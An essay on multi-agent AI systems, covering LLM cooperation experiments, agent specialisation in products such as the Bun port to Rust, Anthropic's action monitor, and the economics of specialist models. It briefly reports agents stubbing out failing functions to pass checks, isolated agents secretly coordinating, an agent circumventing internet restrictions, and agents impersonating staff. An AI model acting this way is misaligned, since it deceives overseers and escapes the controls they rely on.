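Researchers have tested language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way each get 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

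In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions for each setting. When the models had no information about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six models reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never cooperated at higher similarity. Cooperation was much harder in a game with more than two players.

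The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest; they seldom mentioned the common good. They expected a similar player to make the same choice, so cooperating seemed likely to earn them 3 points and defecting 1. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to cooperate.

Kundu and colleagues also expressed it as a mathematical condition. Suppose both players currently cooperate, and each believes that if it changes its choice, the other will make the same change with probability *b*. A player who defects expects 1 × *b* + 5 × (1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b* points. A player who continues to cooperate gets 3 points, so cooperation is stable when *b* is at least 0.5.

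Large groups weaken the guarantee. For *n* equally similar players, a stable result in this theory can leave each of them worse off than the best common strategy by up to

*R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1)),

where *R* is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With *b* at 0.95, the possible loss is 5% of *R* for two players, 37% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Real groups might do much better than this worst case, but near-identity alone promises little to a large collective.

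Specialisation adds to the difficulty, because a planner and a tester with different instructions are not exact copies by Kundu and colleagues' standard, which requires the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. They may still make similar choices about cooperating, but someone would have to measure whether they do. The models themselves were poor judges of similarity. After reading other models' reasoning, they tended to rate those models as very similar to themselves, and Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. A hostile agent could exploit this by pretending to be similar.

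*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested what happens when a model believes it is playing against itself. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. Each point contributed returned 0.8 to the giver and 0.8 to the other player, so a player scored more by keeping everything, but the pair's total was highest when both contributed everything.

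The experimenters told some models that their partner was "another AI agent" and others that it was the same model. The second claim was false, so the experiment tested how models act when they believe they are facing a copy, not how real copies act together. When both players had instructions to put the common good first, all four models contributed less if they believed they were facing themselves, by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When both had selfish instructions, this belief raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points according to the reported averages, although the paper's text describes a decrease. After the experimenters reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, most differences fell below one point. These results give no sign that models reliably favour partners they believe to be copies of themselves.

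Context can affect cooperation even more than beliefs about the partner do. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. Llama 4 Scout almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, however long the history was. In another game, it cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with one round, 99% with three and never with five. Copies with different memories could therefore behave as differently as unrelated models.

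In other experiments, cooperation rates varied widely with the model and the game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most models cooperated more than people, who cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models. Anthropic's models cooperated in 69% to 72% of prisoner's dilemma decisions, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%, so models from the same developer don't necessarily behave alike.

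Greater reasoning ability doesn't reliably make agents cooperate either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often became free-riders in public goods games, taking a share of the pool without contributing to it, while models without such training mostly cooperated. The structure of the group may matter more. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that cooperation could rise when agents played repeatedly within teams and the teams competed with each other, though the effect depended on how well a model understood the game.

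These games score each player separately, but a fleet's operator can give its agents a common goal instead. If two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma both aim for the highest combined score, each does best to cooperate whatever the other does, because the pair gets 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Even a common goal may not be enough to make agents cooperate. In the earlier experiment on free help, several capable models withheld information from a group whose revenue they were supposed to maximise.

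## How far agent systems in use are specialised and interdependent

Companies already sell groups of agents and use them for their own work. Most of what is known about these groups comes from the companies that build them, which rarely compare a group with a single agent on the same budget. Their accounts are still detailed enough to show how the agents in a group differ and roughly what would happen if one were removed.

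### A lead agent and its searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a Claude feature that researches users' questions. A lead agent plans the work and saves its plan to a separate memory, because it may lose part of its context if that exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each one a topic, a format for its answer, and advice on tools and sources. The subagents search separately and report back to the lead agent, which can start more subagents or end the research. When the research ends, a citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

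The subagents do the same kind of work on different topics, which change with each user's question. This is mostly parallel work, like that of the 40 translators with a chapter each. The citation agent is closer to a specialist because it has the same role in every job.

In the version Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran Claude Opus 4 and the subagents ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. The two models have different weights, but both are general models. Opus 4 could have done the subagents' searches at a higher price.

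Anthropic reports that this group did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. If the test is scored out of 100, the single agent scored at most about 53, since the group would otherwise have exceeded 100. So the group made its gain on a test where a single agent did poorly, and Kim and colleagues also found that teams help most on such tasks. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group divided up the search and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

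The group also had more tokens to work with. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that such groups work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. That is a good reason to use several contexts for a large search, but it is little evidence that dividing the work into roles helps.

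Early versions also divided the work badly, starting as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When asked about a shortage of computer chips, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others did the same research on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's instructions. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent, a comparison takes two to four, and complex research may need more than ten with clearly separate responsibilities. The division of labour in this system is therefore set by written instructions, which the company can change quickly.

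When Anthropic published its account, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked. One slow search could hold up the whole group. Anthropic considered most programming less suitable for such groups because fewer parts of the work can be done independently. Newer models have since made large groups of programming agents practical, though people had to design the work carefully.

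### Planners, workers and trained orchestrators

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, described one such design in January 2026. It had first let agents of equal rank choose their own tasks from a shared file. The agents used locks to stop two of them from taking the same task, but often held the locks too long, so twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then separated planners, which study the code and create tasks, from workers, which each complete a task without considering the rest of the project. A judge decides after each round whether to continue. Cursor also tried adding an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

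These roles last for the length of a project, so the group has a real division of labour. Cursor also chooses a model for each role, which means agents in different roles have different weights. However, it found that GPT-5.2, a general model, planned better than a version of GPT-5.1 that OpenAI had trained specially for coding. Newer general models have also beaten older specialist models in other fields.

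The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5, also from January 2026, to work as an orchestrator. The model can direct up to 100 sub-agents and creates their roles as each job requires. During this training, Moonshot changed only the orchestrator's weights and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed, which avoids the difficulty Ngo described in training agents as a group.

Without an incentive to delegate, an orchestrator in training tends to revert to doing all the work itself. Early in training, Moonshot therefore rewarded the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, then phased out that reward so that only success at the task counted. By the company's own measurements, running sub-agents in parallel made some jobs up to 4.5 times as fast.

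Kimi K2.5 is a general model that can program, search and write by itself. Moonshot also trained it as an orchestrator, which added the skill of delegating but did not specialise its weights. If other developers do the same, models will become better at running groups without becoming narrower.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The most detailed public account of a large group of agents concerns Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved the whole program, about 535,000 lines of code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in memory management had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

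In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. His project report is therefore also an AI company's report on its own product.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded this in a table for other agents to use. After a trial on three files, Sumner had the agents translate all 1,448 files. He organised the project as about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents do and review one task from a list before the next begins.

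A typical loop used four copies of Claude. One wrote the code, two reviewed it separately, and one applied the corrections. At the busiest times, 16 of these loops ran in parallel, using 64 copies in total.

The reviewers differed from the writers only in their context and their task. A writer had the original Zig file, the guide and its own reasoning in its context. A reviewer saw only the code changes and was told to assume they were wrong. In one case, a writer's code left another part of the program to close a connection a moment later, but freed the connection's memory immediately. That part would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code looked plausible and passed Rust's checks, but a reviewer found the mistake.

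This is practical support for separating writing code from checking it. Sumner gives the reason people usually give, which is that whoever wrote the code wants it accepted. But he didn't repeat the project with writers reviewing their own work, so nobody knows how many mistakes the separation prevented.

The agents also interfered with one another's work. About two minutes into the main translation, one copy set aside unfinished changes in a shared folder, another restored them, and then a command discarded uncommitted work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the agents among four folders, because a separate folder for each would have filled the disk. Later, a single slow search through the files could freeze the disk for minutes, so although the agents were easy to copy, they had to wait for the machine they shared.

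Agents also took an instruction too literally. When told to get all the code through Rust's checks, they replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. He generally corrected the workflow instead of the code, so one change to a role's instructions altered the behaviour of every agent in that role.

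The project suited this approach unusually well. Once the guide existed, many files could be translated at the same time. Bun also already had a test suite of more than a million checks, written in a language that the port didn't affect, so the agents could check their work without asking anyone. The port passed the full suite on every platform before the merge. The Bun team later found and fixed 19 bugs that the port had introduced.

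At Anthropic's public prices, the work before the merge would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. The copies wrote 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, or 113 for each one written. About 92% of that reading came from a cache, which is much cheaper than processing text for the first time. Single agents also reread their context at each step, so only part of the reading cost comes from working as a group.

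One copy writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would have needed about 80 days to produce as much text. Finishing in 11 days therefore required running many copies at once, whether or not giving them separate roles also helped.

There is some outside evidence that the result works. Sumner says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used the Rust version since June. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code when the latest full release of Bun was still 1.3.14. This fits Sumner's statement but doesn't confirm the cost or how much of the work the agents did without help.

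### Thirty thousand agents at one company

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own figures on its internal use of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Shirin Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000.

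A total this large could describe one vast organisation of agents or thousands of unconnected jobs. If 3,000 separate projects each had ten agents, no group would be larger than a small team. The press reports don't break the total down by role, by model or by how many agents worked together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the building of a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Even a count of agents in each category would show only what they were working on that month. To show specialisation, Anthropic would have to follow the same agents, or the same sets of weights, from one job to the next.

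One lasting division of labour is visible between agents and the systems that check them. An automated monitor examines every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic says it analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000. A second system reviews records of what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

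The monitor is specialised by its permissions, which let it stop the other agents' actions. It is the closest equivalent in these systems to the policing that limits conflict within a body, although it serves the company and the agents have no say in it. Anthropic designed the monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and acted together, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

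Anthropic also measured how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude did 26% of the work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

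These levels describe how much agents depend on people, not how much they depend on one another. One agent completing a task alone and fifty completing it together could both be at AL4. The rise to 26% is therefore evidence that agents have become more capable, but it is compatible with anything from a single generalist to a tightly integrated collective.

### What surveys of companies report

Large AI companies have their own models, unlimited access to them and staff who know them well, so their systems may be unusual. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers more ordinary users, drawing on in-depth interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom worked on agents already in service. About 70% of the agents in service relied on instructions to existing models, without training their weights. About 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

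That leaves roughly 30% with some training of their own, which is an upper limit on the share that use differently trained models for different roles. A bank that trains one model on its documents and uses it for every agent, for example, would be included in the 30% even though its agents all share the same weights. The survey also found that teams made their agents reliable mainly through the design of the surrounding system and seldom through new algorithms. A team that wants a more reliable agent is therefore likely to restrict the agent's tools or add a check before it trains a narrower model.

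Models and methods have changed since these teams answered. Cheaper training could raise the share of teams that train their own models, while better general models could lower it. A repeat of the survey would be more useful if it included a question about whether agents in the same group have different weights.

An Anthropic survey of more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 found that 57% of organisations used agents for work with several stages. For 16%, that work extended across several teams. These figures don't show how many organisations used groups of agents, since one agent can complete every stage of a job. Anthropic sells agents, and the respondents may have been keener on them than most. In 2026, 29% planned to use agents on projects across departments. Such projects give companies more reason to restrict what each agent can access, since an agent that reads personnel files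 should probably not have access to the sales system too.

### Removing one part

Losing every agent in a role can harm a system more than losing one copy of an agent, just as losing the liver harms a body more than losing one liver cell. The entries below are mostly inferences from how the systems work. Cursor's entry is an exception, because Cursor ran its agents without planners before adding them.

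| System | What differs between the agents | If one copy stops | If a whole role disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Context, tools and a choice between two general models | The lead agent can start another searcher | Without searchers, the lead agent has to search alone |
| Cursor's coding system | Context and a choice of general models | Another worker can take the task | Without planners, agents duplicate work and avoid hard tasks |
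| Kimi K2.5 with sub-agents | Mainly the context that a trained orchestrator gives them | The orchestrator can start another | Without sub-agents, the orchestrator works alone, more slowly |
| The Bun port | Context | The loop can start another copy | Without reviewers, more mistakes reach the tests |
| Anthropic's internal platform | Permissions, at least between the monitor and the agents | One job stops until somebody restarts it | Without the monitor, the company has to stop the agents or run them unchecked |

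Losing a copy of an agent does little harm in any of these systems, provided that its work and notes are stored outside its own context. Anthropic built its research system to resume from the point where an error occurred, because starting again would be expensive and annoy users.

When an agent system loses a role, the work gets slower or worse, but the remaining agents can usually take over that role. In the Bun port, a reviewer given the original file and the guide could have written code, because it ran on a general model.

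Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably alter how the subagents behaved. It also couldn't update every agent at once, because some were always in the middle of a job, so it ran the old and new versions side by side and moved users over gradually. Changing one part of the instructions in such a system may mean adjusting the others. This is a mild form of the mutual adaptation that Ngo expected in jointly trained modules, but here the adaptation is in text that engineers can read and restore.

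The agents depend much more on the company that supplies their model than on one another. If Anthropic had withdrawn its model halfway through the Bun port, all the writers, reviewers and fixers would have stopped together. The guide, the tests and the unfinished code would have survived, and another sufficiently capable model could perhaps have continued from them. By contrast, if all of an animal's organs stopped, organs from another species could not take over their work.

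People are also harder to replace than any one agent. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their workflows when something went wrong. A person noticed the empty stand-ins, though an AI supervisor might have done so too.

Anthropic still needs people for some of its most important work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail before publication, so outsiders can't easily check either finding.

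## How fast specialised collectives could form

An operator can give a thousand agents different roles in one morning, but reorganising a company around those roles may take years. Anyone estimating the speed therefore has to specify the level of specialisation they mean, such as the roles of individual agents or the structure of a whole company.

### From minutes to years

Agents specialise through context in minutes once somebody has decided what they should read, but deciding can take longer. Sumner spent about three hours on the guide for the Bun port, and every later copy could load that guide.

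Further training takes hours to weeks. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a small model needs only a few processor-hours, so a developer can add a skill overnight. Large models need more computation. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, took about 198 hours (just over eight days) on 512 processors. Gathering the examples can take longer than the training. If an operator's agents handle 2,000 suitable requests a day, collecting 10,000 examples takes 5 days and 100,000 takes 50.

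Building a new model takes months. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model in just under two months, according to its technical report (2024). Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Release dates are another rough guide. OpenAI released a new numbered version about every eight weeks between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to a list of models that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026. Some of those versions may be further training of an older model, so building a model from scratch probably takes longer than eight weeks.

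Hardware usually takes years to build. The chip manufacturer TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began production there in late 2024. Data centres can take less time. xAI says it fitted out the first version of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building and chips that another company had already designed.

Institutions are probably the slowest level, and the best evidence about them comes from an earlier technology.

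### Factories and electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to make factories more productive. Power stations began supplying customers in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached half roughly two decades later.

Part of the delay came from the design of existing factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put up lighter buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. An owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to tear it down.

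A company that gives each employee's old role to an agent is like a factory owner who replaced only the steam engine. It may have to change who approves payments, who can see which records and how departments pass work to each other before specialised agents are very useful.

The comparison fails where the work is already digital. A software company doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out, and it can copy a good arrangement of agents to another office in minutes. New companies can organise themselves around agents from the start. The decades David describes are therefore a poor forecast for programming, but may be a better one for hospitals, banks and government departments, where laws and contracts also have to change.

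### Clusters of yeast

Biology has a much faster example. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) grew single-celled baker's yeast in tubes of liquid and each day moved only the fastest-sinking yeast to fresh food. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days all ten populations had evolved "snowflakes", clusters in which new cells stay attached to their mother cells.

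Later work found that this can happen even sooner. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that snowflakes evolve in as little as 7 days, through a single mutation. That is perhaps 30 to 50 generations, since such experiments produce four to seven generations a day. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes a repeat of the experiment with a dairy yeast whose ancestors separated from those of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Each day, the researchers let each culture settle for seven minutes and kept only the bottom 6.7%. Clusters evolved in all ten populations by the tenth round, after about 70 generations.

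Snowflakes also avoid some conflict without evolving a defence. When a cluster grows too large, it breaks, and each piece that comes off descends from one cell, so the cells in a cluster are nearly always genetically identical.

Clustering is only the first step towards a body. Ratcliff and colleagues reported that more cells in later snowflakes killed themselves, which weakened the clusters and let them break into more offspring. They described this as a simple division of labour, but it is very limited, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* still calls snowflake yeast a model of "undifferentiated" multicellularity. In a longer experiment that Bozdag and colleagues described in 2023, some snowflakes evolved to be about 20,000 times larger over 600 days, or roughly 3,000 generations. The main changes were in size and toughness.

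Separate cell types took far longer to evolve in nature. The alga *Volvox* is a fairly simple case, with small swimming cells and large reproductive ones. Herron and colleagues estimated in 2009 that its ancestors split from single-celled relatives at least 200 million years ago. Some of the differentiation evolved early in that period, so it took less than the full 200 million years. Still, no experiment with snowflake yeast has come close to producing cell types as different as a liver cell and a neuron.

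AI seems to be following the same order so far. Developers connected agents into groups within a few years of building the first ones, but the members still have general-purpose weights. Beren, a blogger whose essays develop the body analogy, calls recent swarms of agents "kind of the slime-molds of superminds".

The rates in yeast don't carry over to AI. Yeast has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas a developer can design the change. The selection was also unusually harsh, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that it doesn't copy any particular natural environment. Converting generations into time also depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as a generation of AI. Seventy generations would take nearly 11 years if a generation is a new model every eight weeks, or ten weeks if it is a new set of instructions every day.

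### How long a specialist has to pay for itself

For a developer, the important question is whether a specialist can earn back its cost before a general model replaces it. Let *s* be the money the specialist saves each month, *T* the number of months until a general model does the job equally well at the same price, and *C* the cost of building the specialist. Building it is worthwhile if

*s* × *T* > *C*.

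*T* depends on how far ahead the specialist starts and how fast general models improve. If its lead is *L* points on some scale of ability and the best general models gain *g* points a year, then

*T* = 12 × *L* / *g*.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can serve as the scale. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table is for a specialist that costs $100,000 and starts 3 points ahead.

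| Gain by the best general models | How long the lead lasts | Monthly saving needed if the specialist is ready at once | Monthly saving needed if building it takes four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 26 weeks | $16,700 | $19,700 |
| 15 points a year | 10.4 weeks | $41,700 | $67,700 |
| 30 points a year | 5.2 weeks | $83,300 | $361,000 |

The middle row is close to the recent rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Models without such training gained 6 points a year. If progress slowed to that rate, the same specialist would keep its lead for about two and a half times as long after it was built. If the rate of progress doubled, as in the last row, four weeks of building would use up most of the lead.

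Even the best general models don't lead for long. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top place on the index after GPT-4, up to June 2026. The median model held it for about seven weeks, compared with 352 days for GPT-4. Epoch AI counted any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, so some of these leads would be somewhat longer under a stricter rule.

Another comparison, from Epoch AI, gives a longer period. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. They scored an average of 8 points lower, a difference that would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. Progress comes in jumps, so a model can match the leader from several months ago and still be far behind the current one. Converting points into time is therefore only approximate.

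The index also measures general ability, and a specialist in tax law might beat every other model at tax while scoring badly on the rest, so its lead has to be measured with a test of the job itself. Such leads can be short-lived even in fields where specialists seem well protected. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* relates that in November 2026 Anthropic said its general model Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten most systems built specifically for robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Simulation is easier than a factory, though, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

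A specialised model may last longer if it competes on price rather than skill. Meta's Muse Ember, built to handle repetitive tasks while a larger model plans, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS. Fable 5.2 costs $8, or 80 times as much. If Fable's price halved every six months and Ember's stayed the same, Fable would take more than three years to become as cheap. But Ember's main competitor is probably a cheap general model, and that price gap is smaller. Anthropic, for example, recommends its small model Haiku 5.5 for simple sorting and routing.

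A developer can also rebuild a specialist each time a better general model appears. Suppose $80,000 of the $100,000 went into collecting and checking examples, and $20,000 into training. The developer can reuse the examples, so the next version costs only $20,000. At 15 points a year, it has to save about $8,300 a month to recover that cost. The role could last for years, with a new model filling it every few months.

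### How much work there is

In the model, the saving *s* grows with the amount of work, which fits an older theory. George Stigler argued in *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951) that firms in a small industry have to do most tasks themselves because independent specialists would have too few customers. As the industry grows, separate firms take over individual tasks. If it later shrinks, the remaining firms take those tasks back.

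Suppose the $100,000 specialist saves one cent per request. To pay for itself, it needs about 4.2 million requests a month in the middle row of the table and about 8.3 million in the bottom row. A specialist can therefore remain worthwhile when general models improve four times as fast, if the number of requests also quadruples.

Stigler's specialists were firms, which had to raise money, hire people and find customers. A trained model can serve every customer from the day of its release, so a market that is already large can support an AI specialist almost immediately. But a general model can reach the same customers just as quickly, and its developer can spread its cost over other markets too. Market growth therefore favours both kinds of model, rather than only specialists as in Stigler's account, and the outcome depends on which kind costs less at the larger volume.

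### Longer tasks and work that is hard to check

Some division of labour exists only because agents lose their way in long tasks. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the time horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original series.

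Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours and the best model has a horizon of 5 hours. The operator may have to split the job into eight pieces and check each one. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours after a year, and a single agent then has an even chance of finishing the whole job. Longer horizons would therefore remove one reason to split up work, although operators might respond by giving groups of agents much longer jobs.

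These measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

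The open-ended tasks gave less impressive results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that led its index.

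Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A developer can train a specialist model quickly in these fields, but general models also improve quickly in them, so the specialist's lead doesn't last long. Where success depends on judgement, general models seem to improve more slowly and a lead might last longer, but the developer would find it harder to train the specialist or even to show that it was better. This may help explain why clearly successful specialists are rare in both kinds of work.

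### Common standards

Agents from different companies can work together sooner if they share rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. A tool that supports it, such as a calendar or a database, lists what it can do, and any agent that supports the protocol can then use the tool without special software. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which came out in April 2025, covers work between agents. Each agent publishes a "card" with its skills and address. Another agent can read the card, send a task, track its progress and collect the result.

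Standards of this kind make specialists easier to find and brief, so they should speed up the division of labour. They should also make agents slower to depend on each other, because partners become easier to replace and have less reason to adapt to one group. Agent2Agent was designed for agents that keep their memory and internal workings private, which is close to the opposite of the direct exchange that proponents of the body analogy expect.

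A private format for exchanging internal states could have the reverse effect, and a company could adopt it throughout as fast as it updates its software, without waiting for competitors to agree.

### Computing power and liability

The number of agents also depends on how much computing power is available to run them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general. More capacity makes larger groups affordable, but it also makes general models cheaper, which reduces the saving from using a small specialist. If a task costs $50,000 a month with a general model and $5,000 with a specialist, the specialist saves $45,000 a month. If both prices fall by 90%, it saves only $4,500 a month, and a specialist that costs $100,000 to build is no longer worth building unless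 it handles much more work.

Unclear responsibility for harm may keep agents from different companies from forming collectives. In October 2026, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during a safety evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. According to Epoch AI, the agents reached no private data. If they had caused damage, the company that made the model, the company that ran the evaluation and the company that supplied the tools could each have blamed the others.

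The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under it, someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market can become liable as its manufacturer. A firm that retrains a general model as a medical specialist could therefore take on risks it would avoid by giving the general model written instructions instead. Several firms can also be liable for the same damage, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep a group of agents under one owner. Clear contracts and insurance could reduce both effects, but courts and insurers will probably need years to work out the details.

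### The pauses of 2026

Safety incidents interrupted AI development several times in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools.

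If developers paused training for only the largest models, existing specialists would keep their leads for longer. A two-week pause would extend a ten-week lead to about twelve weeks. A ban on tool use would stop the collectives themselves, because agents need tools to act.

So far the delays have been short. By 17 November, Hong had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model. The index doesn't show a slowdown either. Epoch AI's trend from September projected a score of about 168 for the best model in mid-November, and the website Globaia gives 174 for Fable 5.2. The two scores are not on quite the same scale, since Epoch AI changed its method on 4 November and Globaia's chart puts GPT-4 at 122, where the September table had 126. If the scales matched, the difference would represent about five months' progress.

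A pause of several years, by contrast, would give companies time to reorganise around a fixed set of models, and specialists time to earn back much higher costs. However, the general models that kept their skills before the pause would still be available, so dependence would become more profitable without becoming necessary.

### Forecasts with dates

The best-known dated forecast of a large group of AI agents is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an expert programming agent in March 2027. By September it has 300,000 copies of a more capable successor, which do AI research much faster than people.

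Anthropic had about 30,000 agents in August 2026. If that number grew by a factor of 4.6 a year, in line with the capacity to run agents, it would reach about 73,000 in March 2027, well short of the scenario's 200,000 copies. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's count covers only one of its platforms, and an agent in that count may do more or less work than a copy in the scenario.

Assessments of the scenario's overall pace differ. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that current progress is several months ahead of the scenario. He relies on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

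Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. By his account, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. The two assessments measure different things at different companies, and Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has released less detail. A general index can also rise quickly while long, messy projects remain difficult.

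Neither assessment is strong evidence for or against the body analogy. The scenario's agents are copies of one model, so they resemble Ngo's collective AGI more than a body, and the scenario's dates are for how capable and numerous the agents become. Beren expects individual minds to lose their self-sufficiency, but calls the idea "highly variable over short timescales and ultimately speculative". None of these forecasts gives a date by which agents will be unable to function outside their group.
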